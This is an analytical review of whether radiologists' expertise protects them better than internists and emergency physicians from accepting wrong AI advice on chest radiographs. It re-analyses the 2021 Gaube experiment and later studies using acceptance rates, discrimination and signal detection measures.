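# Does clinical expertise protect against over-reliance on AI advice? Radiologists and non-specialist physicians reading chest radiographs

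## Who reads chest radiographs and what over-reliance means

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting wrong advice from an AI system when one's own reading, or a proper check, would have given a better answer. Chest radiographs, or chest X-rays, are useful for studying it because physicians with very different training read them. Radiologists train for years in image interpretation. Internists (specialists in adult medicine) and emergency physicians have far less formal teaching in it, but they read many of the same images and often act on them before a radiologist has looked. Whether radiologists' training protects them when the software is wrong depends partly on how "protects" is defined.

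### The image and its blind spots

A radiographer makes a chest radiograph by sending X-rays through the chest onto a detector. The lungs are mostly air, so the rays pass through them and they appear dark. Bone, heart and fluid absorb more of the rays and appear pale. Physicians look for pneumonia, fluid around the lung (a pleural effusion), air between the lung and the chest wall (a pneumothorax), and small round shadows called nodules, some of which are cancerous. The examination is cheap, uses little radiation and is one of the most common in radiology worldwide, according to *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*.

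A chest radiograph shows a three-dimensional chest as a flat image. A nodule can be hidden behind the heart or a rib, and overlapping ribs can look like a nodule where none exists. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, Rudolph, Fink and colleagues (2021) had nine physicians grade 563 chest films from emergency patients. They agreed less about the left side of the chest than the right for every finding except pneumothorax, probably because the heart covers much of the left lung. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* lists places where readers overlook abnormalities, including the top of the lung (the apex), the angle between the heart and diaphragm, the areas around the aorta and the root of the lung, and the bones.

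AI software also misses findings in some of the places that physicians find hard to read. The system in *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* tended to miss signs of tuberculosis and small cavities when faint scarring at the apex lay partly behind the collarbones or upper ribs. If other products have the same weakness, AI advice will sometimes be wrong where physicians find errors hardest to catch.

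### Who reads the film, and after what training

In many hospitals the first reader at night is not a radiologist. *Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019) describes a West Virginia hospital where emergency physicians read plain films from early evening until 6:30 the next morning, and a radiologist gave the final interpretation after that. Over three years the emergency physicians made 16,111 such readings, 45.1% of them of the chest, and the radiologists agreed with 93.5%. This rate is a poor guide to how often an emergency physician catches a real finding, because the hospital's log did not separate agreement that a disease was present from agreement that nothing was wrong. Earlier studies cited in the paper put agreement between 52% and 99%. The low end came from films read as pneumonia, a diagnosis on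 which radiologists also differ. In some other hospitals a radiology resident (a physician still in specialist training) covers the night and issues a provisional report, as in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*.

Rudolph and colleagues set a harder test, with a deliberately high share of films showing disease. They compared three residents in cardiology, gastroenterology and trauma surgery who worked in the emergency department with three radiology residents who had about the same years of experience. Three fully qualified radiologists supplied the reference readings. The non-radiologists missed more effusions, pneumonias and pneumothoraces than the radiology residents did. In the worst comparison, they missed more than half of the pneumothoraces. They also took 17.9 hours on average, compared with 7.7 for the radiology residents. The groups were very small,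 and the study included no experienced emergency specialists.

The difference in formal training is easiest to measure in the United States, where a single body, the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), sets the rules for all three residencies. Under the diagnostic radiology requirements of ACGME (2025), a resident completes a clinical year and then 48 months of radiology, with at least five hours of teaching a week. The programme must handle at least 7,000 examinations a year for each resident. Residents must complete 12 months of radiology rotations before they may interpret examinations without direct supervision. ACGME's *Diagnostic Radiology Case Log Categories and Required Minimum Numbers* (2023) requires at least 1,900 chest X-rays per resident.

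Under the internal medicine requirements of ACGME (2026), training lasts 36 months. Residents must have sufficient knowledge of "interpretation of clinical tests and images", but the requirements set no number of films. The committee deliberately did not list the imaging studies that residents must perform, because such a list would soon be out of date. Under the revised emergency medicine requirements of ACGME (2026), training lasts 36 or 48 months. Residents must be competent in interpreting radiographs and have a "structured experience" in doing so, which can be either a rotation or a series of lectures.

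*Radiology Education Among Emergency Medicine Residencies* (Villa, Wheaton and colleagues, 2021) surveyed how programmes use that latitude. Leaders of 142 emergency medicine programmes replied, out of 252 contacted. Of these programmes, 62% had no formal radiology instruction, and 76% gave between zero and two hours a month outside clinical shifts. A radiology resident's five hours a week come to about twenty a month. Yet about 91% of respondents said they at least sometimes base clinical decisions on their own reading of a radiograph, and only about half said a senior radiologist was always available.

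These figures describe curricula, which are a rough measure of skill. An emergency physician with fifteen years of night shifts has seen many chest films and can also examine the patient. Still, the gap in training is wide enough for researchers to treat the two groups as different kinds of reader. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave both groups the same chest films with advice that was sometimes wrong. They call radiologists "task experts" and internists and emergency physicians "non-task experts". These labels refer only to reading chest films, so an internist may be the better doctor for the patient and still be a non-task expert.

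### What AI advice looks like

The simplest form of advice is a label, perhaps with a score, such as "pneumothorax, 0.87". Many products also mark a region with a box or a heatmap, which colours the part of the image that contributed most to the result. Others give a suggested diagnosis in words. The newest use language models that can take images as input to draft a whole report for the physician to edit. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, also lists the triage flag, which moves a suspicious film to the top of the reading list before anyone has opened it.

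The form of the advice affects how a physician can check it. A physician can compare a marked region with the image in seconds, if the mark is in the right place. If the advice is only a label, the physician has to search the image for the finding. A drafted report contains many statements, some of them about absences ("no pleural effusion"), which the physician can verify only by searching the whole area again.

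It also matters whether advice arrives with the image or only after the physician has committed to an answer. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, general practitioners and emergency doctors first recorded whether they saw a pneumothorax and then received the alert. This order leaves an essential record of what the physician thought before seeing the advice.

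### Following wrong advice and being wrong anyway

In a hypothetical case, a 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department at three in the morning with chest pain after a fall. His chest radiograph shows a small pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, visible as a thin pale line with only black beyond it. The AI system suggests "rib fracture, no pneumothorax".

Suppose two doctors read a chest radiograph that shows a pneumothorax, and the AI wrongly suggests a rib fracture instead. Dr A would have noticed the line marking the pneumothorax on her own, but she reads the suggestion first, checks the ribs, finds something that could be a fracture, and agrees. Dr B often misses signs at the top of the lung and would have written "rib fracture, no pneumothorax" with or without the AI. Their charts contain the same wrong diagnosis and the same wrong advice, but the advice changed only Dr A's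 diagnosis. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs an *unaided reading*, a diagnosis made on the same image without any advice.

Dr B may also have over-relied on the advice. He might have seen the line if he had enlarged the top of the lung and adjusted the contrast. If so, he accepted wrong advice that a proper check would have exposed, which is over-reliance even though he would have done no better alone. The definition covers both this and cases where advice makes a reader do worse than he would have alone, but experiments can usually measure only the latter.

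The opposite error, *under-reliance*, is rejecting or discounting correct advice that would have improved the answer. It would have occurred if the system had correctly suggested a pneumothorax and Dr B had dismissed the suggestion.

Three further terms describe attitudes behind such errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. It may cause over-reliance but is not the same thing, since Dr A might have followed a colleague's wrong opinion just as readily. *Algorithm aversion* means judging advice less favourably, or using it less, because it is said to come from an algorithm, and *algorithm appreciation* is the reverse. To detect either, an experimenter has to give people identical advice labelled as coming from a human or from a machine.

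*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* places these attitudes on a single line, with aversion at one end, automation bias at the other and the best performance somewhere between. The picture is handy but leaves something out. A physician who accepts every second suggestion at random sits in the middle of the line and gains nothing from being there. What counts is which suggestions the physician accepts. So it helps to keep two quantities apart. The *tendency to agree* is how readily someone accepts advice overall, right or wrong. *Discrimination* is how much more often they accept right advice than wrong advice:

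discrimination = acceptance rate for right advice − acceptance rate for wrong advice

where the acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the physician's diagnosis agrees with the advice.

### Three senses of "protect"

The claim that expertise protects radiologists may mean that they make fewer wrong final diagnoses than non-specialist physicians when the advice is wrong. This sense matters most directly to patients, who are affected by a wrong diagnosis whatever its cause. The claim may instead mean that wrong advice reduces radiologists' accuracy less, compared with how they would have done alone. Or it may mean that radiologists are better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

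The three can give different results. Suppose two groups decide whether each film shows a pneumothorax. They get right advice on 100 films and wrong advice on another 100, and each group's unaided accuracy is the same on both sets. All the numbers are invented.

| | Radiologists | Non-specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without advice | 85% | 70% |
| Wrong final diagnoses under wrong advice | 30% | 35% |
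| Accuracy lost to wrong advice | 15 points | 5 points |
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 30% | 35% |
| Discrimination | 60 points | 60 points |

The radiologists make fewer errors in their final diagnoses, 30 against 35. But wrong advice harms them more, lowering their accuracy from 85% to 70%, while the non-specialists fall only from 70% to 65%. This is partly because people who already miss many findings have fewer correct answers to lose. The groups tie on discrimination between right and wrong advice, and the only remaining difference is that the non-specialists agree slightly more often with advice of either kind.

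A good discrimination score may reflect skill at judging advice, or only skill at reading films. If the radiologists had read the films without seeing the advice, they would have agreed by coincidence with right advice 85% of the time and with wrong advice 15% of the time, for a score of 70 points. That is higher than the 60 they scored when they saw the advice. The same calculation gives the non-specialists 40, so for them the advice raised the score. Here too, an unaided reading is needed to distinguish the two skills.

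### Two opposed expectations

Expertise might be expected to protect against over-reliance because a radiologist can check the suggestion against the image, knows to look behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, and has reason to trust her own reading when it differs from the AI's. Research outside medicine supports this expectation. Gaube and colleagues cite work in which people discounted others' advice relative to their own judgement, and a study in which algorithm appreciation faded among participants with high expertise in the subject. But a specialist who discounts whatever a machine suggests will reject some right advice as well as some wrong advice, so she will agree with it less often without getting better at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

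The contrary expectation is based on how people search. A suggested diagnosis can act as an anchor, from which later judgement moves too little, and can lead the reader to look for features that fit it, as happened to Dr A. Gaube and colleagues point to earlier research that found both habits in diagnostic work, including radiology. They add that physicians usually ask a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves, whereas software can give its answer first. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes two kinds of clinician. One forms a hypothesis before consulting the system and then verifies any disagreement, while the other anchors on the output and settles disagreements by deferring to it. The distinction is conceptual; he does not claim to have observed two such groups, and he does not tie the better habit to specialists. An expert with a long reading list has good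 reason to save time, and can use a system's months of correct answers as an excuse to check less. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* raises the possibility that a radiologist's early aversion to AI turns into automation bias as familiarity grows.

An older re-analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, which *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* summarises, hints that skill can be a disadvantage when reading with computer marks. It covered 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without the marks. With the marks, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six strongest readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7). The second estimate rests on only six readers and fifteen difficult cancers. Because the two figures concern different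 cancers, they also do not show that weaker readers would have avoided a drop on the difficult ones.

If expertise protects radiologists because they check the advice, wrong advice should reduce their accuracy less than it reduces other physicians', and they should be better at telling right advice from wrong. If a suggestion steers everyone's search, their accuracy may fall as much as other physicians', or more. Under both expectations, radiologists will probably make fewer wrong diagnoses because they read films better to begin with. A lower error count is therefore compatible with both, and choosing between them requires unaided readings and direct tests of the psychological causes.

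## The 2021 experiment with radiologists, internists and emergency physicians

To compare radiologists with non-specialists directly, Gaube and colleagues emailed staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada and recruited 138 radiologists, 80 internists and 47 emergency physicians. All of them read the same eight chest X-rays, with correct advice on six and wrong advice on two. The experiment can show how often each group accepted the advice, although the paper's headline figures need some explanation first. Because nobody read an X-ray without advice, it can't show how much harm the wrong advice did.

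### The films and the advice

A panel of three radiologists chose candidate films from the open MIMIC Chest X-ray database, and the team picked the final eight with a senior radiologist. They wanted a range of diseases and difficulty, and they included films that test known weaknesses, such as those with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lung.

Human experts, not an AI system, wrote all the advice, both right and wrong. Each piece consisted of radiological findings and a primary diagnosis. For the wrong advice, the experts wrote plausible findings that supported the wrong diagnosis. Six more radiologists then helped ensure that both versions were believable. The wrong advice therefore resembles a competent colleague's mistake. AI software can also make mistakes that no colleague would make, and physicians may find those easier to reject.

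Each physician received all eight pieces of advice from a single named source. For some it was "CHEST-AI", described as a well-trained deep-learning model, and for the rest it was "Dr. S. Johnson", described as an experienced radiologist. Both were said to perform on a par with experts. The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy among the radiologists or among the internists and emergency physicians, so most of the figures below combine the two sources.

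Each physician received wrong advice on two films, drawn at random for that physician. Gaube and colleagues made wrong advice the minority because they expected any system in actual use to be right more often than wrong. Because of the random draw, every film appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so a difference in accuracy between right and wrong advice cannot be due to the wrong advice falling on harder films.

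For each film, the physician read a short clinical history and the advice, and could open the image in a viewer with zoom and contrast controls. The advice was shown from the start, so physicians did not have to commit to a first impression before seeing it. They rated the advice and then gave a diagnosis. The instructions estimated 10 to 15 minutes for the whole study, or less than two minutes for each film and its six questions.

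### What counted as a correct answer

Physicians could accept the suggested diagnosis, accept it with a slight modification, or reject it and type an alternative. The scoring depended only on whether they accepted the advice and whether the advice was right:

| | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, with or without a modification | Correct | Incorrect |
| Rejects and gives an alternative | Incorrect | Correct |

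The alternative diagnosis a physician typed did not affect the credit they received. For example, if the film of the hypothetical man with a small pneumothorax came with the suggestion "rib fracture, no pneumothorax", a physician who rejected it and typed "pneumonia" would get the same credit as one who typed "pneumothorax", even though the first had missed the air around the lung.

"Accuracy" under wrong advice is therefore the rate at which physicians rejected the advice, and it probably overestimates how many reached the right diagnosis. The overestimate is probably larger for internists and emergency physicians, who read films less well on average and so are more likely to replace one wrong diagnosis with another. There is also a smaller underestimate, because a physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis but added the right one as a "slight modification" got no credit.

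### Two results that seem to disagree

Both groups did much better with right advice than with wrong advice, by 40.10 percentage points for radiologists and 37.53 for the internists and emergency physicians. If this gap measured the damage done by wrong advice, the radiologists' training would have given them no protection.

Gaube and colleagues also looked at individuals. They called a physician "susceptible" if he or she gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, which in this design meant on both films. Radiologists look better protected on these figures, since 27.54% of them were susceptible, compared with 41.73% of the other physicians. Both pieces of wrong advice were rejected by 28.26% of radiologists and 17.32% of the others.

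The paper's discussion concludes that physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss wrong advice, and that the general tendency to agree with advice was "particularly true for physicians with less task expertise". *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the team's summary for the publisher's community site, also describes over-reliance as "more pronounced" among internists and emergency physicians. The paper does not report how often each group accepted right advice and wrong advice, so it cannot confirm that difference.

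### Working out the acceptance rates

Gaube and colleagues did not report the rates and statistical tests below, which are calculated from their published percentages. The rates can be recovered because every answer in the experiment was either an acceptance or a rejection. The team's raw data are online, so exact counts could replace these figures.

Each physician rejected neither, one or both of the two pieces of wrong advice. Among radiologists, 27.54% rejected neither and 28.26% rejected both, which leaves 44.20% who rejected one. Among the other physicians the same subtraction leaves 40.95%. The average rejection rate is the share who rejected both plus half the share who rejected one:

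radiologists: 28.26% + (44.20% ÷ 2) = 50.4%

internists and emergency physicians: 17.32% + (40.95% ÷ 2) = 37.8%

These are also the groups' accuracy rates when the advice was wrong. Adding the published gaps of 40.10 and 37.53 points gives their accuracy when the advice was correct, which equals the rate at which they accepted that advice.

| Calculated from published shares | Radiologists | Internists and emergency physicians |
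|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90.5% | 75.3% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 49.6% | 62.2% |
| Published gap in accuracy | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |
| Discrimination | 40.8 points | 13.1 points |

One step in this needs checking. The paper says that radiologists performed "40.10% better" with right advice, which might mean 40.10% of the lower figure and not 40.10 percentage points. Four other published figures, none of which went into the calculation, can settle it. Gaube and colleagues report how many physicians answered all eight films correctly and how many answered half or fewer correctly. If the rates in the table are right, and each physician's answers are roughly independent of one another, those shares should be close to the following:

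| | Published | Expected from the calculated rates |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with a perfect score | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| Radiologists with half or fewer correct | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Other physicians with a perfect score | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Other physicians with half or fewer correct | 27.6% | 26.5% |

The agreement is close. Under the alternative reading, about 3.5% of radiologists should have had a perfect score, compared with the published 13.0%. The gaps are in percentage points.

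A later experiment offers a rougher check on how often physicians accepted correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) used the same patient cases but gave only correct advice. Its regression implies that a typical internist or emergency physician accepted about 85% of advice that was labelled as human and came without marks on the image, and a typical radiologist about 93%. Both rates are higher than the calculated 75% and 90%, and the difference between the groups is smaller, but radiologists still have the higher rate. The later analysis left out two of the eight films.

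### What the accuracy gap measures

Because accuracy under wrong advice is one minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice, the published gap can be rewritten:

gap = acceptance of right advice − (1 − acceptance of wrong advice)

gap = acceptance of right advice + acceptance of wrong advice − 1

Both acceptance rates have a plus sign in the formula for the gap, so the gap rises whenever a physician accepts more advice of either kind. It therefore measures the tendency to agree with advice.

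A physician with excellent judgement and one with none can both show a small gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice. A physician who accepts every suggestion scores 100% with right advice and 0% with wrong advice, a gap of 100 points. One who accepts all the right suggestions and none of the wrong ones has a gap of zero, but so does one who tosses a coin over every suggestion and is right half the time in both conditions.

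The other physicians were readier than radiologists to accept wrong advice and less ready to accept right advice. These gaps were similar in size, so the two groups were about equally ready to agree on average. When right and wrong advice are given equal weight, radiologists accepted 70% of it and the other physicians 69%. The physicians saw six films with right advice and two with wrong advice, and across all eight, radiologists accepted more of the advice, 80% against 72%. These figures do not fit the statement that physicians with less task expertise had the stronger general tendency to agree.

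The gap also has a second meaning, which explains why it tempts readers to treat it as harm. If the physicians had first read the films alone, the gap would split into two parts, the improvement that right advice brought and the damage that wrong advice did:

gap = (accuracy with right advice − unaided accuracy) + (unaided accuracy − accuracy with wrong advice)

Without an unaided reading, the experiment shows only the sum of the benefit from right advice and the harm from wrong advice. Two invented unaided scores that fit the results illustrate the problem. If the radiologists would have scored 85% alone, right advice raised their score by about 5 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 35. If the other physicians would have scored 55% alone, right advice raised their score by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 17. Wrong advice would then have harmed the radiologists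 about twice as much, even though the gap between scores with right and wrong advice was nearly identical in the two groups. With other invented scores, the other physicians would have been harmed more.

The gap does show that the advice changed diagnoses. On the same eight films, radiologists accepted the right diagnosis nine times in ten when they were shown it, and accepted a wrong diagnosis half the time when they were shown that instead. It is unlikely that so many would have reached those particular wrong diagnoses unprompted.

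### Telling right advice from wrong

Discrimination is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the rate for wrong advice, whereas the gap adds the two rates. Radiologists accepted right advice 41 points more often than wrong advice. For internists and emergency physicians, the difference was 13 points. If each answer is treated as independent, the 28-point difference between the groups has a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 37 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

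Research on human use of AI now commonly distinguishes between agreeing with AI advice and being able to tell whether it is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the "ability to discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and to act on it.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that began with the detection of faint signals in noise, offers a more formal way to separate the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice-taking. They count following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. The theory then assumes that a person has some internal sense of how believable each suggestion is, and accepts those that pass a threshold. Two numbers summarise the person's behaviour:

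d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

c = −½ × [z(acceptance of right advice) + z(acceptance of wrong advice)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the person separates right advice from wrong, and is zero if they can't tell them apart. The second, c, describes the threshold, and is negative if the person leans towards accepting advice.

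For radiologists, z(0.905) is 1.31 and z(0.496) is −0.01, so d′ is about 1.3 and c about −0.65. For internists and emergency physicians, z(0.753) is 0.68 and z(0.622) is 0.31, so d′ is about 0.4 and c about −0.50. These values describe pooled groups, so the average d′ of individual physicians could differ somewhat. Still, both groups leaned towards accepting advice to a similar degree, while their d′ differed greatly.

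Benk and Miller (2026) found a similar pattern among laypeople. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a particular theme, with or without imperfect AI help. Task knowledge predicted how well participants could tell real themes from false ones but did not affect how much evidence they required before saying yes. A direct recommendation lowered that requirement, and Benk and Miller infer that it did so as much for experts as for novices. The task was a word puzzle and the "experts" were laypeople who knew more, so the parallel with radiology is only suggestive.

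Unexpectedly, the radiologists' advantage came mostly from accepting right advice. On average, a physician in the less specialised group rejected about 1.5 of the six pieces of right advice and accepted about 1.2 of the two pieces of wrong advice, while a radiologist rejected about 0.6 and accepted about 1.0. Radiologists made 1.2 fewer errors over the eight films. More than three quarters of that difference came from accepting right advice, and only a quarter of an error per physician came from rejecting wrong advice. Internists and emergency physicians made more errors by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice, even though the experiment is known as a study of over-reliance. This is partly because they saw three times as much right advice as wrong, and right advice would presumably also be more common with any usable product.

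As in the earlier invented example, the 41 and 13 points may partly reflect skill at reading films. Berger and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. That isn't possible with the 2021 experiment because it has no first answers.

Results from Berger and colleagues give some reason for caution about the radiologists' high score. They sorted participants by unaided accuracy in five studies where the same people judged cases with and without advice. The studies covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos and predictions of rearrest. The best performers showed no systematic advantage over the worst in d′ or in their threshold. If radiology works the same way, much of the difference between 41 and 13 points arises because radiologists read films better. Patients would benefit just as much, but training would not have taught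 radiologists when to distrust a suggestion.

### Are the groups statistically different?

Gaube and colleagues analysed radiologists and the other physicians separately, as planned in their preregistration. They therefore reported no direct test of whether the two groups responded differently to wrong advice, and a significant gap in each group does not show whether the groups differ. The published figures can be used to test this approximately.

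The accuracy gaps come from a logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The coefficient for right advice was 2.39 for radiologists, with a standard error of 0.24, and 1.91 for the others, with a standard error of 0.23. In other words, right advice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 11 among radiologists and about 7 among the others. The difference between the coefficients is 0.48 and its standard error is

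√(0.24² + 0.23²) = 0.33

which gives a p value of about 0.15. A difference of that size would not be surprising if the groups really had equal gaps.

The model also let the gap vary with the label on the advice, and these two coefficients appear to describe only the advice labelled as AI. Averaged over both labels, the gaps are about 2.25 and 1.66 in log-odds. The difference of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.23 and a p value near 0.01. In percentage points, the gaps differ by only 2.6, with a standard error of about 5. The results differ because the log-odds scale magnifies differences near 0% and 100%, and the radiologists' 90% is closer to 100% than the others' 75%.

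So whether the gaps differ depends on the scale and on whether the comparison includes advice labelled as coming from a human. However the gap is calculated, the radiologists' is at least as large as the other physicians'. Since the gap measures readiness to agree, this is weak evidence that radiologists were slightly more willing to accept advice in general. It does not show whether wrong advice did more harm to radiologists or to the other physicians.

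Of the 138 radiologists, 38 were susceptible, compared with 53 of the 127 other physicians, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 26, p about 0.015). Average acceptance of wrong advice, which is a better summary because it uses all the answers, was 12.6 points lower for radiologists, with an interval of roughly 4 to 21 points. Radiologists therefore did better in the first sense of "protect", because they gave fewer wrong final diagnoses after wrong advice, although they still gave them about half the time.

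### Can two films identify a susceptible physician?

The word "susceptible" suggests a type of person, and some later authors have read the result that way. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, for example, reports that substantial subgroups of both kinds of physician "repeatedly followed incorrect advice". "Repeatedly" here means twice in two attempts, which is not unusual even for someone with no particular tendency to follow wrong advice.

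Suppose that all radiologists are identical and that each has a 49.6% chance, the group's average, of accepting any piece of wrong advice. The chance that a given radiologist accepts both pieces of wrong advice is then 0.496 × 0.496, or 24.6%. About a quarter of these identical radiologists would be labeled "susceptible", and about a quarter would reject both pieces and appear critical of the advice. For the other physicians, the same calculation uses their average of 62.2%.

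| Wrong advice rejected | Radiologists, observed | Radiologists, by chance | Other physicians, observed | Other physicians, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither piece ("susceptible") | 27.5% | 24.6% | 41.7% | 38.7% |
| One piece | 44.2% | 50.0% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Both pieces | 28.3% | 25.4% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

In each group, about four more physicians were susceptible than expected by chance. Neither excess is statistically significant alone (p about 0.17 for radiologists and 0.15 for the others), but because both are in the same direction, pooling the groups lowers the p value to about 0.05. Differences in difficulty among the eight films would, if anything, slightly lower the numbers expected by chance. Some physicians may well be more easily led than their colleagues. But the correlation between a physician's responses to the two pieces of wrong advice was only about 0.12 or 0.13,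 so one response was a poor predictor of the other.

The difference between 27.5% and 41.7% reflects a difference in the groups' average acceptance of wrong advice, but it is not evidence that internal and emergency medicine contain more physicians of a susceptible kind. If every internist had the same 62% chance of accepting each wrong suggestion, the result would be nearly the same.

This also helps to explain why none of the personal characteristics the team measured significantly predicted who was susceptible, in either group. The result puzzled the team, who called for research into what does predict susceptibility. If luck decided most of the labels, no characteristic could have predicted them well.

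*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of the public's response to health advice from AI, claims that the susceptible radiologists (27.54%) performed no worse on average than the rest, and infers that something other than a lack of expertise made them follow the advice. The first claim cannot be true of overall accuracy, because a susceptible radiologist got two of the eight films wrong by definition and could score at most 75%, while the average for all radiologists works out at about 80%. Gaube and colleagues observed only that many susceptible physicians had relatively high overall accuracy, which is possible with a score of six out of eight.

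The small number of wrong suggestions also makes it pointless to calculate discrimination for each physician. Anyone who accepted all six right suggestions and neither wrong one has acceptance rates of 100% and 0%, for which d′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses how to test people's ability to check AI output, describes a standard correction that adds half a response to each count. But with only two wrong suggestions, a physician who agreed with all eight suggestions, and so showed no discrimination, would get a corrected d′ of 0.5, which is higher than the value for internists and emergency physicians as a group.

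Showing each physician more wrong suggestions would solve the problem. If each radiologist had seen ten and had about a one-half chance of accepting each, fewer than one in a thousand would have accepted all ten by chance. If even 5% had accepted all ten, that would have been strong evidence of lasting differences between physicians.

### Limits of the comparison

The most serious limit is the lack of an unaided reading, because some of the physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis might, like Dr B, have missed the abnormality anyway. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) similarly says that the experiment did not show clinicians abandoning "a measured prior intuition". Gaube and colleagues left out this baseline on purpose. Physicians already get advice from colleagues, and the team argued that checking a suggestion is a different task from producing a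 diagnosis, so they compared two supposed sources of advice. This was a sensible way to learn whether an AI label matters, but it did not measure whether expertise protects in the second sense, by reducing harm from wrong advice.

Eight films is also a very small sample. The large number of physicians makes the group averages fairly precise for these films, but it does not make the films more representative of chest radiography. The statistical models allowed for differences among physicians but not for differences among films, so their standard errors do not cover the uncertainty from the choice of films. The difference between the groups might have been larger with more findings that only a radiologist would recognise, or absent with a set of obvious pneumonias.

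The physicians worked online for a chance to win a raffle, and their mistakes could not harm a patient. They could not examine anyone or call a colleague. This may have especially disadvantaged the internists and emergency physicians, who normally have the patient in front of them. People may also read less carefully in a web survey. Gaube and colleagues reply that some physicians in both groups had perfect scores, even on cases with wrong advice. But the 18 radiologists and five other physicians with perfect scores are about as many as the average acceptance rates would produce by chance, so their scores are weak evidence of how carefully most people read.

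Between 68% and 79% of the physicians in each specialty were aged 25 to 34, and the study included residents. Some of the "task experts" had therefore not finished their radiology training, which may have made the two groups more alike than fully qualified radiologists and internists would be. Gaube and colleagues note that less experienced physicians may be more prone to rely on advice, so senior staff may accept wrong advice less often than this sample did.

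The groups also differed in experience. Radiologists averaged 7.2 years, emergency physicians 6.0 and internists 3.8, with an average of about 4.6 for the two non-radiology specialties combined. More experience was associated with higher accuracy among radiologists but not among the other physicians, so part of the difference between the groups may come from time in practice. The team adjusted for years of practice within each group but analysed the groups separately, so no published comparison between radiologists and the other physicians makes that adjustment.

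## Later experiments on the same cases: annotations, example images and stated confidence

Two later experiments reused the eight chest films from 2021 and changed what came with the advice. In one, published in 2023, arrows on some films pointed to the abnormality. In the other, published in 2024, every suggestion came with a confidence percentage and either a box on the film or an example image of the suggested disease. Only the 2024 experiment included wrong advice. The title of the 2023 paper singles out internists and emergency physicians as the ones who benefit from annotated advice, but the paper's evidence that they benefit more than radiologists is weak.

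### Arrows, with right advice only

For the 2023 experiment, Gaube and colleagues recruited 117 internists and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists in the United States and Canada. Each physician again received written findings and a suggested diagnosis for every film, but this time all the advice was correct. For four films, chosen at random for each physician, the image viewer also showed arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. This is a *local explanation*, meaning one specific to the image. The analysis covers six of the eight films. It excludes a normal film, which had nothing to point at, and a film whose arrows were missing because of a technical fault.

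Arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among internists and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.41 points among radiologists (p = 0.120). Only the first gain is statistically significant, but each p value compares one group's gain with zero. As with the 2021 results, these separate tests do not show whether the gain differs between the groups.

The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows how misleading this shortcut can be. A result with p = 0.005 looks very strong and one with p = 0.2 seems to show no effect, yet they are only 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be about 1.1 times its standard error, which often happens by chance.

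Gaube and colleagues did not publish a test of the difference between their groups, but their p values allow an estimate. A p value of 0.042 means that the gain was about 2.03 times its standard error, which must therefore be about 2.78 points. The same step gives 2.19 points for radiologists. Then:

difference between the gains = 5.66 − 3.41 = 2.25 points

standard error of the difference = √(2.78² + 2.19²) = 3.5 points

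The difference has a p value of about 0.5 and a 95% interval of roughly −5 to 9 points, so either group could have benefited more. If the true difference were 2.25 points, an experiment would need more than 4,000 physicians to detect it reliably. The team had planned for 128 in each group but fell short, and it acknowledged that it might have missed small effects, especially between the professions. Its main regression did not let the effect of arrows vary with expertise.

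Percentage points also understate what the radiologists gained, because they had fewer errors to remove. The published averages imply that radiologists accepted about 90% of the advice without arrows and 93% with them, while the other physicians went from about 79% to 85%. These estimates assume that the effects of the arrows and of the AI or human label add together, which reproduces a published average for radiologists to within a tenth of a point. Arrows therefore removed about a third of the radiologists' errors and a little over a quarter of the other physicians'. Gaube and colleagues suspected that high scores had hidden some of the radiologists' benefit. They also suggested that radiologists may not need an arrow when they already know where to look from the written findings.

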